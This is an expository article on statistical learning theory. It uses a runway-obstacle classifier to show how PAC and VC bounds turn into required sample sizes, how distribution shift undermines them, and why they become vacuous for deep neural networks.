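# Limits of statistical learning theory for setting sample sizes when training and operating data differ

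## What a sample-size requirement promises

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will also hold for new cases. It began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's introduction, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). Its best-known results, which go back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, relate the number of examples and the flexibility of a model to the difference between the model's error on those examples and its error on new data. A sample-size requirement is the number of examples these results give for a chosen flexibility and a tolerable difference.

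Engineers usually want to know how many examples are enough to claim that a model will be wrong in at most 1% of cases in use. Developers are expected to provide related bounds under European aviation guidance. A formula can give the number of examples only after someone specifies which cases count, how confident they need to be in the claim, and whether the examples are for training the model or checking it.

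### A runway classifier

In a small example system, a camera photographs a runway, and software reduces each image to 10 measurements, one of them brightness. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "blocked" if the total exceeds a threshold and "clear" otherwise. Training sets the 10 weights and the threshold so that the outputs match the labels, which are the correct answers people have attached to a collection of images. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that training could return, here the classifiers given by every possible choice of weights and threshold.

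The training images come from an archive that is 99.9% day and 0.1% night. In operation, 80% of the images will be day images and 20% night images. Only these proportions change. Day images look the same in the archive and in operation, as do night images, and brightness alone is enough to tell day from night. The target is an error of at most 1% in operation, with 95% confidence. A random sample of 10,000 archive images contains about ten night images, compared with about 2,000 in a sample of the same size from operation.

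### Error, sample and confidence

A loss function assigns a cost to each answer. The simplest one charges 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is just the frequency of mistakes. With that loss, the true error of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh case from a stated distribution $D$:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct answer. Nobody can observe the true error directly. What a developer can count is the empirical error, the share of cases in a given sample on which the classifier is wrong. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the empirical error. A small gap is no proof of a good model, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out, only of an honest estimate. A classifier that is wrong on 30% of its training images and on 30% of fresh ones generalises perfectly.

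The subscript $D$ matters because a classifier's true error depends on the distribution of images it is measured on. Suppose that obstacles appear darker than the concrete by day but brighter than it under landing lights, and that training produces weights that work by day. In the extreme case, the classifier gets every day image right and every night image wrong. Its true error is then 0.1% on the training distribution, a tenth of what the engineer tolerates, but 20% on the operating distribution, which is the one the engineer's claim is about.

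A loss function that only counts mistakes treats a missed obstacle and a false alarm equally, so an error rate of 1% could consist entirely of missed obstacles. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) object that the theory's loss functions measure an abstract distance between prediction and truth, whereas safety is about harm to people. The theory allows other loss functions, so a developer can answer part of this objection by giving missed obstacles more weight, but has to fix that weight before computing any guarantee.

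A sample carries information about a distribution only if something links the two. The usual link is the assumption that all cases come independently from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). The theory assumes almost nothing else. The distribution can have any shape, and the developer need not know it.

Independence and sameness can each fail without the other. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf regard handwritten digits from many different writers as a safe case of independent sampling. The independence assumption fails in drug discovery, because lab tests are expensive and researchers hand-pick the compounds they label. Runway images would also violate it if they were successive video frames. 10,000 frames from 20 landings carry far less information than 10,000 images from 10,000 landings. Sameness fails when the operating data come from a different distribution than the training data.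 Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare the standard theory's learner to a student "tested only on types of problems that were covered in class."

Even when the assumption holds, a sample can be misleading by chance. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a visitor to an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, who happens to taste only bad ones. In the runway archive, a random sample of 1,000 images has a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of containing no night images. Guarantees therefore come with two tolerances. Epsilon is the tolerated error (in some theorems, the tolerated gap), and delta is the tolerated probability that the sample was misleading. The runway target sets epsilon to 0.01 and delta to 0.05.

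A guarantee of this form is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and comes from a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Probably" refers to delta and "approximately" to epsilon. The sample complexity of a hypothesis class is the smallest number of i.i.d. examples that meets both tolerances for any distribution. The guarantee still applies to only one distribution at a time. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), which proposes an extension to whole families of objectives, describes ordinary PAC learning as the study of performance under a fixed loss and a fixed distribution.

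The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams each drew their own sample of the required size and trained on it, no more than about one in twenty should end up with a model outside the tolerance. No team can tell from its training sample alone whether it is one of them.

Training can be guaranteed to reach a low error, such as 1%, only if some function in the hypothesis class makes no mistakes, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the realizability assumption. Without that assumption, the guarantee is only that the error will be within epsilon of the lowest error any function in the class can achieve. If the best possible weights for the runway still get 4% of images wrong, no quantity of images will bring the classifier down to 1%, and the developer needs better measurements or a different class.

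True error is a probability, so the error rate over the finite number of cases a deployed system handles can differ from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the observed rate can be much higher when those cases are few. A runway classifier with a true error of exactly 1% has about an 8% chance of making three or more mistakes on 100 independent images. Varshney's earlier paper, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), contrasts web portals, which can average over billions of clicks, with medical diagnosis, where a model may serve only a handful of patients and the average gives little information about any one of them.

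### Training a model and checking a finished one

Developers commonly split their examples into three sets. They use training data to fit the model's adjustable numbers, such as the runway classifier's weights, validation data to help choose between candidate models or settings, and test data for a final check of the chosen model. Operating data are the cases that arrive in use, often without correct answers attached. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, draws similar distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines testing data as those used for an independent evaluation that confirms expected performance before a system goes on the market or into service. This definition specifies the purpose of the data but not which distribution they come from.

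The number of examples needed to train a model and the number needed to check a finished one are different quantities, and people often quote one as if it were the other.

Checking is the easier problem. The classifier is already fixed when the developer draws the test cases, so each case works like one toss of a biased coin, and the test error is an average of such tosses. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives a bound for $n$ fresh test cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

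$$|\text{true error} - \text{test error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a gap of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 18,400 cases. A safety claim only needs protection against a true error that is higher than the test error, so the 2 inside the logarithm can be replaced with a 1, which lowers the number to about 15,000. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives this figure and also derives 10,000 from a rougher approximation. Halving the gap requires four times as many cases.

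Fifteen thousand test images would not necessarily be enough to establish the runway target. They limit the gap to one point, so by this formula a claim of "at most 1%" requires a test error of zero. Sharper calculations need fewer cases when errors are rare, because the outcomes then vary less. The formula does not include the model's size, so a classifier with eleven adjustable numbers and a network with a billion need the same number of test cases.

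Training is harder because the sample determines which function comes out. The procedure searches the hypothesis class for a function that does well on the training examples, and if even one bad function does well by luck, the search may return it. An extreme case is a memoriser, which stores every training image with its label and answers "clear" to everything else. Its empirical error is zero, but it has learned nothing about new images. A training guarantee therefore usually has to cover every function in the class at once, and the number of examples it requires grows with the flexibility of the class, usually measured by the VC dimension. For deep networks, *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates that such guarantees require perhaps trillions of examples or more, on tasks where thousands often suffice in practice.

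Checking a model takes relatively few cases only while the test set stays fresh. If a developer compares $r$ finished models on one set and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all of them, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(2r/\delta)$. With 20 candidates, the requirement rises from 18,400 cases to about 33,400. If the developer looks at the test result, changes the model and tests again on the same cases, the new model depends on the test set and the simple formula no longer applies. The three-part split is meant to prevent this reuse.

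Fresh test cases can still be unrepresentative of the operating data. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, observe that developers usually divide one collection into training and test data. The two parts then resemble each other, but their relation to the operating data is unknown or assumed. Fifteen thousand test images from the runway archive would include about 15 night images, and the classifier that fails on every night image would show a test error of around 0.1%. Kuwajima and colleagues propose specifying the make-up of the test data in the requirements. In their example for automated driving, 40% of cases are fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and each condition has its own performance target.

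### How operating data come to differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and the operating distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) report in their review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, that developers often make a "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and run-time data all share one distribution. This assumption can be false in several ways, which call for different remedies.

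In a covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night. The runway system is a milder case because its archive contains some night images. Any given set of ten measurements has the same correct answer in the archive and in service, but the dark combinations appear 200 times as often in service.

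Class frequencies can also change while the inputs within each class keep their distribution, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls this prior probability shift. Many authors call it label shift, but the meaning of that term varies, and Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with the arrival of an entirely new class.

Sometimes the correct answers change, which is known as concept shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness. After the criteria are revised, the same description of a patient can call for a different diagnosis. On the runway, a new rule might count a vehicle parked on the shoulder as a blockage. The images would look the same as before, so no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

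Other inputs never occurred in training. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the image, because the training set had no such images. For these inputs, the model's output depends entirely on what Varshney and Alemzadeh call inductive bias, the preferences built into the choice of hypothesis class.

Whether the developer should have foreseen the input depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the written list of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues place a Chinese traffic sign outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that ODD, so having only a few training images of it is a gap in the data.

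Finally, any of these changes can happen gradually. The lens of a traffic camera wears, for example, and its images degrade a little each month. Kuwajima and colleagues warn that the distance between test data and operating data can keep growing after development ends, so a test set that matched operation at release may not match it two years later.

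## How a VC bound produces a number of samples

About 18,400 images were enough to check a finished runway classifier to within one percentage point, but only because nobody had used those images to choose the classifier. A VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) bound extends the calculation to a classifier that training has chosen from a hypothesis class using the images. This section first assumes no distribution shift, so the camera in service records the same mix of images as the archive, 99.9% day and 0.1% night.

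### One fixed classifier

Take a classifier $h$ that someone wrote down before seeing any images. Its empirical error $L_S(h)$ on a sample $S$ of $m$ images is, like a test error, an average of zeros and ones. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the probability that a sum of such outcomes lands far from its expected value. For zeros and ones the result is

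$$P\big(|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\epsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

This is the earlier test-set formula, solved for the probability instead of the gap.

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states the inequality for outcomes that are independent and bounded, but not necessarily from the same distribution. The inequality shows only that the average is likely to be close to its expected value. We assume a single distribution when we write $L_D(h)$ for that expected value. If the images come from the archive, the expected value is the error on the archive, and we can call it the error in operation only if operation has the same distribution.

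### Finitely many classifiers

Hoeffding's inequality fails for a classifier that training selected, because selection favours classifiers that were right by chance. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on 10 images. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. A developer who keeps the best will probably have a classifier with an empirical error of zero and a true error of 50%.

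The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the class $H$ contains $|H|$ functions, the probability that any of them has a gap above $\epsilon$ is at most $|H|$ times Hoeffding's figure. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

The required number of samples grows with the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the number of functions adds only about 3,500 images to the runway requirement.

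For the runway, a computer that stores the 10 weights and the threshold as 32-bit numbers has 352 bits to set, so it can represent at most $2^{352}$ different classifiers. With that many classifiers, the formula gives a sample size of about 1.24 million images. The union bound adds no assumption about where the images come from beyond the one already made for each single function. It holds whether or not the classifiers tend to make their mistakes on the same images.

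### Counting labellings instead of functions

Counting stored settings gives an answer that doubles if the developer switches to 64-bit numbers, although the classifier is hardly any more flexible. For weights that can take any real value, the count is infinite. But most of those settings label the sample in the same way as other settings do. For example, changing the brightness weight from 0.300 to 0.301 will usually leave the output the same on every image in the sample. A VC bound therefore uses the number of different labellings the class can produce on $m$ inputs, where a labelling assigns "blocked" or "clear" to each input. The growth function, $\Pi(m)$, is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any $m$ inputs, and it is at most $2^m$.

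A class shatters a set of $m$ inputs if it can produce all $2^m$ labellings of that set. The VC dimension, $d$, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane shatter any three points that are not in a row. They cannot shatter the four corners of a square, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Every other set of four points also has a labelling that lines cannot produce, so lines in a plane have VC dimension 3.

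For a linear classifier with $n$ measurements, the VC dimension is $n+1$, so it is 11 for the runway classifier, which has ten. That classifier can produce all 2,048 labellings of a set of 11 inputs, made up of one input with every measurement at zero and ten inputs that each have a single measurement at 1 and the rest at zero. The threshold alone decides the output for the all-zero input, and each weight can then put its own input on either side of the threshold.

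The classifier also has eleven adjustable numbers. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable numbers, but not always. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a class built from a sine wave whose only adjustable number is its frequency. The class has infinite VC dimension because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

Once there are more inputs than the VC dimension, the number of labellings grows far more slowly than $2^m$. This is Sauer's lemma:

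$$\Pi(m)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}\;\le\;\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d}\qquad\text{for } m>d+1$$

There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible labellings of 100 images, but a class of VC dimension 11 can produce at most about $1.6\times10^{14}$ of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved a version of this bound in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They pointed out that either a class produces all $2^m$ labellings for every $m$, or its growth function stays below $m^k + 1$ for some fixed $k$. Several mathematicians found the bound independently.

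Sauer's lemma is purely combinatorial and holds for any set of inputs, including a mixture of archive and operating images, so it still applies under distribution shift.

### The imagined second sample

We cannot simply replace $|H|$ with $\Pi(m)$ in the union bound, because there are still infinitely many gaps to control. Two classifiers that agree on every training image have the same empirical error, but they may disagree everywhere else, so their true errors and their gaps can be very different.

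Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this by removing the true error from the problem. They compared the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of $m$ images. Some classifier may have a gap of more than $\epsilon$ between its empirical error on the training sample and its true error. The choice of this classifier may depend on the training sample but not on the imaginary one. Because the classifier is fixed with respect to the imaginary images, its error on them will be within $\epsilon/2$ of its true error with probability at least one half, provided that $m\ge 2/\epsilon^2$ (20,000 for the runway). When this happens, its errors on the two samples differ by at least $\epsilon/2$. The probability that some classifier has a gap above $\epsilon$ is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's errors on the two samples differ by at least $\epsilon/2$.

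This replacement works only if the imagined images come from the distribution that the claim is about. The training images do not yet have to come from that distribution too.

The next move does. Pool the $2m$ images, shuffle them, and deal them out again into two samples of $m$. If all the images came independently from one distribution, every way of dealing them out is equally likely, so we can hold the pool fixed and think only about the shuffle. A classifier now matters only through its labelling of the pool, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings to $\Pi(2m)$. For any one labelling, the two errors differ by $\epsilon/2$ only if the shuffle happened to deal noticeably more of the mistakes to one side. The probability of that is at most $2e^{-\epsilon^2m/8}$. Adding up over the labellings, and doubling for the replacement step, gives the theorem of 1971:

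$$P\big(\text{some } h\in H \text{ has a gap above } \epsilon\big)\;\le\;4\,\Pi(2m)\,e^{-\epsilon^2m/8}$$

The shuffling step in the derivation requires both samples to come from the same distribution. Suppose the training sample is 10,000 archive images, about 10 of them taken at night, and the imagined sample is 10,000 images from an operation with 20% night images, or about 2,000. A random shuffle of the pooled images would put about 1,005 night images in each sample and would almost never produce the actual split of 10 and 2,000. The mistakes of a classifier that fails at night are split the same way, so the derivation would treat such a classifier as very unlikely, even though this split is normal under the shift.

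In the formula, one factor grows as a power of $m$ while another shrinks exponentially, so their product eventually becomes small enough. For the runway, this takes about 14.2 million images. The pooled 28.4 million images then have up to about $10^{75}$ labellings, the exponential factor is about $10^{-77}$, and multiplying these together with the 4 gives 0.05. If the VC dimension were infinite, $\Pi(2m)$ would be $4^m$, and no number of images would be enough.

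### When a classifier fits every example

Much smaller numbers are possible if training finds a classifier with no mistakes at all on the examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), worked out this case using the same pair of samples. The danger now is a classifier whose true error is above $\epsilon$ but which fits all $m$ training examples by luck. With probability at least one half, it will make at least $\epsilon m/2$ mistakes on the imagined sample. So the pool contains at least $\epsilon m/2$ mistakes, and the shuffle dealt every one of them to the imagined side. That is like tossing $\epsilon m/2$ coins and getting only heads, and its probability is at most $2^{-\epsilon m/2}$. The chance that any such classifier exists is then at most $2\,\Pi(2m)\,2^{-\epsilon m/2}$, and the following number of examples brings it down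 to $\delta$:

$$m\;\ge\;\max\left(\frac{4}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\;\frac{8d}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\epsilon}\right)$$

For the runway, the confidence term on the left is 2,129 and the term with the VC dimension is 91,030. The larger term sets the requirement, so about 91,000 images are needed. This figure is high partly because the formula was rounded to keep it simple. Solving the inequality before it numerically gives about 31,700 images.

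People, including Blumer and colleagues, usually state this result for the case where some function in the class is perfect. But the theorem in their appendix allows any fixed rule to generate the correct answers, whether or not the class contains that rule. With probability $1-\delta$, every function in the class that fits all the examples still has a true error of at most $\epsilon$. Assuming a perfect function only guarantees that some function in the class will fit the examples. A developer whose linear classifier gets all 91,000 archive images right can therefore use the result without knowing whether a perfect linear classifier exists.

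This version does not apply if the classifier gets even one image wrong. Blumer and colleagues also cover the case of a few mistakes, starting from a later theorem of Vapnik's. For the runway, their inequality implies that about 212,000 images are enough to guarantee a true error of at most 1% for any classifier that is wrong on at most 0.5% of them, or about 1,060 images. The inequality also allows for wrong labels and for images with no single correct answer, although the error is then measured against labels with the same faults.

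### When no classifier fits

In the general case the developer cannot count on a low training error and wants the gap to be small for every function in the class, good or bad. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives this bound with explicit constants, and Tang (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, teaches it in the same form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in the class,

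$$|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(em/d)+2\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here the runway needs about 58.4 million images to bring the right-hand side down to 0.01.

If the gap is at most $\epsilon$ for every function, the trained classifier's error is within $2\epsilon$ of the best in the class, as Tang shows. Training returns the function with the lowest empirical error. That error may be up to $\epsilon$ too low, and the best function's empirical error may be up to $\epsilon$ too high. Getting within one percentage point of the best this way means setting the gap at half a point, which raises the requirement to about 254 million samples.

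### How few examples could ever be enough

Each of these numbers of images is sufficient, but fewer might also be enough. Showing that a smaller number would fail requires a lower bound, whose proof constructs a distribution on which every learner errs too often with that many images.

With a perfect function in the class, the simplest such distribution has two inputs, a common one with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a rare one with probability $\epsilon$. A learner whose sample contains only the common input has to guess the answer for the rare one. Blumer and colleagues conclude that learning needs at least $\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ examples, or about 297 for the runway. Their second lower bound grows with the VC dimension but hardly depends on $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small, and for the runway it is only about 10. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples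 Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, combines the two effects by having $d-1$ rare inputs share a total probability of $8\epsilon$. The class shatters these inputs, so the answers for those in the sample carry no information about the others. A learner that has seen at most half of them can only guess the answers for the rest. Learning therefore needs at least $(d-1)/(32\epsilon)$ examples when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/8 and $\delta$ at most 1/100, even with unlimited computing power. With $d=11$ this is only 31, but the result shows that the requirement grows in proportion to $d/\epsilon$, matching the upper bound up to a factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that this factor cannot be removed from a bound that covers all learners that merely fit their examples, because for every VC dimension there are classes where some such learner needs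 it.

Without a perfect function, a single input is enough to cause trouble. Suppose its label is "blocked" slightly more or slightly less than half the time, with a difference of $\epsilon$ between the two frequencies of the labels. The learner has to find out which way the coin leans, and *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that this takes at least $0.5\ln(1/(4\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples, about 8,050 for the runway. Spreading the same difficulty over $d$ shattered inputs gives a second requirement of $d/(512\epsilon^2)$, about 215. The textbook sums up the general case in one line, with unspecified constants $C_1$ and $C_2$:

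$$C_1\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\;\le\;m\;\le\;C_2\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Theorists call such bounds matching because they depend on $d$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ in the same way. For the runway, however, the lower bound is 8,050 samples and the upper bound is 58 million, a range that may be too wide for an engineer who needs an actual number.

### The runway count, seven ways

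The table lists the runway figures for $d=11$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. One row comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) document *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which gives $\sqrt{(d\ln(2m/d)+\ln(1/\delta))/m}$ as a simplified upper bound on the gap.

| Guarantee at 95% confidence | Calculation | Images |
|---|---|---|
| True error at most 1% if the classifier fits every image | Counting 32-bit settings | 24,700 |
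| The same | Blumer and colleagues, closed formula | 91,000 |
| True error at most 1% if at most 0.5% of images are wrong | Blumer and colleagues, appendix | 212,000 |
| Gap at most one point for every function | Counting 32-bit settings | 1.24 million |
| The same | EASA, simplified formula | 1.4 million |
| The same | Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with Sauer's lemma | 14.2 million |
| The same | *Understanding Machine Learning*, with constants | 58.4 million |

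The biggest jump, from tens of thousands of samples to millions, reflects a real difference in what the developer wants to establish. One mistake is enough to show that a classifier is not perfect. A classifier with a true error of 1% gets through $m$ examples without a mistake with probability $0.99^m$, which is below 5% at $m = 299$. Telling a true error of 4% from one of 5% means comparing two noisy averages, and the noise shrinks only with the square root of $m$. The required number of samples therefore grows with $1/\epsilon$ in the first case and with $1/\epsilon^2$ in the second. In the two rows that count settings, where nothing else changes, the ratio is almost exactly $1/(2\epsilon)$, or 50.

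Blumer and colleagues discuss this choice and regard the larger bound as more robust. It lets the developer estimate the true error of any linear classifier from its observed error, which is necessary when the labels contain noise or the correct rule is not linear. This is probably the situation to plan for when a system has to work on real camera images.

The last three rows differ because of how their formulas were proved, not because of anything about the runway. All three formulas have the same shape and differ mainly in the constant in front of $d$, which is 1 in the simplified formula, 8 in the 1971 theorem and 32 in the textbook. Using an imagined second sample in the proof, for example, turns Hoeffding's exponent of $2\epsilon^2m$ into $\epsilon^2m/8$, which is sixteen times weaker. The textbook loses almost another factor of four in a line of algebra that merges two square roots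 into one. Stopping before that line gives 15.6 million images, while continuing to the textbook's closed formula gives 213 million. An easier proof in an earlier chapter, which the book describes as improvable, would give about 700 million.

The figure of 1.4 million deserves some caution for the same reason. The guidance gives the formula without deriving it, and its constants are smaller than those Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved. I would read the figure as an order of magnitude, not a guarantee. Many theoretical papers leave the constant unspecified, as Aaronson and colleagues do with $C$ when they restate the 1989 theorem. Such a bound shows how the required number of samples grows, but nobody can compute the number from it.

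Counting is cruder than the VC argument but gives better numbers in both halves of the table. With 11 adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, there are relatively few classifiers to count, and the counting proof doesn't need the second sample that loosens the VC bound. Blumer and colleagues had noticed that counting often gives slightly better numbers for finite classes. They also give an example where it does worse: for linear classifiers on $n$ yes-or-no measurements, the counting bound grows with $n^2$ and the VC bound only with $n$.

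A proof written for one particular class can do much better than either. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights, where the true concept is the rectangle between 150 and 185 pounds and between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, so it can only err in the four strips between its own rectangle and the true one. Its error is at most $\epsilon$ if the sample contains a point in each of four strips of probability $\epsilon/4$, one along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle. At the runway's tolerances this takes $\frac{4}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$, or about 1,750 examples. The general formula gives about 33,100 for rectangles, which have VC dimension 4.

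### What the number covers

The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that all the images come from the same one. The number of samples therefore has to be large enough for the worst possible distribution. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, stresses that these are worst-case bounds, which show that some function and some distribution require this much data, though not necessarily the ones the developer has.

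The bound also covers every function in the class simultaneously, so it holds whatever the training method. The developer can run several algorithms, restart them, adjust a weight by hand and keep whichever result looks best, all without needing more images. But the bound requires just as many images for a training method that tends to find good functions. The class must also be fixed before anyone looks at the data. If the developer inspects the archive and then invents an eleventh measurement to fix the remaining mistakes, the search has covered a larger class than the one with VC dimension 11. The same is true if someone used these images to tune the software that produces the ten measurements.

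The guarantee bounds an average. A true error of 1% is the probability of misclassifying a new image drawn at random, and it does not apply to any particular image. The classifier has no random component, so if it misclassifies an image once, it will misclassify that image every time.

A bound on the average error also does not protect a rare condition. If a condition makes up a share $p$ of the distribution, the error within it can be as high as $\epsilon/p$ without breaking the guarantee, so when $p$ is below $\epsilon$ the guarantee does not limit that error at all. The classifier that fails on every night image therefore stays well within the permitted 1% if night makes up only 0.1% of the distribution. To guarantee a night error of at most 1% through the overall average, the developer would need to set $\epsilon$ to 0.00001, which requires about 179 million archive images under the formula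 of Blumer and colleagues. A separate sample of 91,000 night images would give the same assurance, provided that the classifier fits them all.

Finally, the guarantee does not cover the lowest error the class can reach, which *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the approximation error. More images reduce only the estimation error, the extra error from picking a function other than the best one in the class. A richer class can reduce the approximation error, but it has a higher VC dimension and so needs more images. Adding the squares and pairwise products of the ten runway measurements lets the boundary between "blocked" and "clear" curve, but it raises the VC dimension from 11 to 66 and the number of images from 91,000 to about 546,000. The formula does not show whether a curved boundary would fit the runway any better. Some of the approximation error may remain whichever class is used,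 for instance if glare makes a blocked runway and a clear one produce the same ten measurements.

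## Why the numbers are unusable for large neural networks

For a classifier with eleven adjustable numbers, the formulas gave sample sizes from 24,700 to 58 million images. Suppose the runway developer now discards the ten measurements and trains a neural network directly on the pixels. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, applies a simple function to the sum, and sends the result to units in later layers. The most common such function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which number from a few hundred in small networks to many billions in large language models. This section still assumes that the training and operating distributions are identical, so any problem with the bounds comes from the network, not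 from a shift.

### The VC dimension of a network

For the linear classifier, the VC dimension equalled the number of parameters. For a network it also depends on the number of layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers, $d(W,L)$, lies between two similar expressions:

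$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\;d(W,L)\;\le\;C\,WL\log W$$

Here $c$ and $C$ are unspecified constants. Spreading the same number of parameters over twice as many layers can therefore roughly double the VC dimension.

In the proof of the lower bound, the extra flexibility comes from storing a whole row of labels as the binary digits of one weight. The first layer selects the weight that belongs to the input, and the later layers strip off its digits until they reach the right one. More layers can strip off more digits, so each weight can store more labels. With the constants in this construction, a network with 13 layers and a million parameters can have a VC dimension of almost 10 million. If its parameters are stored as 32-bit numbers, the network can represent at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ different functions. Shattering $d$ inputs takes $2^d$ functions, so its VC dimension cannot exceed 32 million.

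For a network with a VC dimension of 10 million, the closed formula of Blumer and colleagues gives a sample size of about 83 billion runway images, even if the network fits all of them. The simplified formula in the European aviation guidance gives about 1.2 trillion for a gap of one percentage point.

Better constants would not solve the problem, because Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that there is a distribution on which every learner needs at least 31 million examples to reach a 1% error with 99% confidence. Runway images are surely easier than that worst case, since blocked runways tend to look alike. But the VC formula contains only $d$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, so the developer cannot account for this.

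### A quadrillion examples

Engineers in the transport industry have done this calculation for their own purposes. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a working group from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, wanted to connect a model's error on a dataset to its error in operation. They used a VC bound of the form

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

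For a deep network with a VC dimension $d$ of 100,000 and a gap $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, the bound requires a sample size $m$ of at least around $10^{15}$. The first term alone gives this figure if $C_1$ is 1, because $d/\epsilon^2$ is $10^5$ divided by $10^{-10}$. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would need about a million years to collect that many.

This number is so large mainly because the tolerance is so small. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the same formula gives a billion examples. But the white paper's example is a pedestrian detector that misses one pedestrian in a million, and a tolerance of one percentage point would be useless for checking that rate.

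The calculation may understate the VC dimension. Delseny and colleagues set it equal to the number of parameters for a small network with 301 parameters, but Bartlett and colleagues show that the VC dimension of a deep ReLU network can exceed its parameter count. The white paper describes the approach as theoretically correct but "practically intractable".

### Networks that fit random labels

A bound is vacuous if it is so loose that it rules nothing out, such as an error of at most 100%. VC bounds can be vacuous even for small networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives an example using MNIST, a standard collection of about 60,000 handwritten digits for training. On MNIST, the bound is already vacuous for a network with only 72 units in its first layer. Each image has 784 pixels, so those units have 56,448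 incoming weights, almost as many as there are training images.

Real networks are flexible enough to fit random labels, so we cannot dismiss the bound as too pessimistic by assuming that they are far less flexible than their VC dimension suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in a 2017 experiment, which Dziugaite and Roy summarise. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reached almost zero training error while the test error stayed small. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same training procedure again reached almost zero training error and took only slightly longer.

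If the two runway labels were assigned by coin toss, every classifier would have a true error of 50%, and a network that fitted every training label would have a gap of 50 points. A VC bound holds for every distribution, including this one, so if a network can fit $m$ random labels, any VC bound for $m$ examples must be at least 50 points, even when the labels in the actual archive follow a clear pattern.

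The small test error on real photographs must then depend on something a VC bound leaves out, such as the data or the training procedure. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. When the labels have a pattern, it evidently finds functions that generalise, although the class also contains functions that fit the same examples but do not.

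### Whether uniform bounds can explain deep learning

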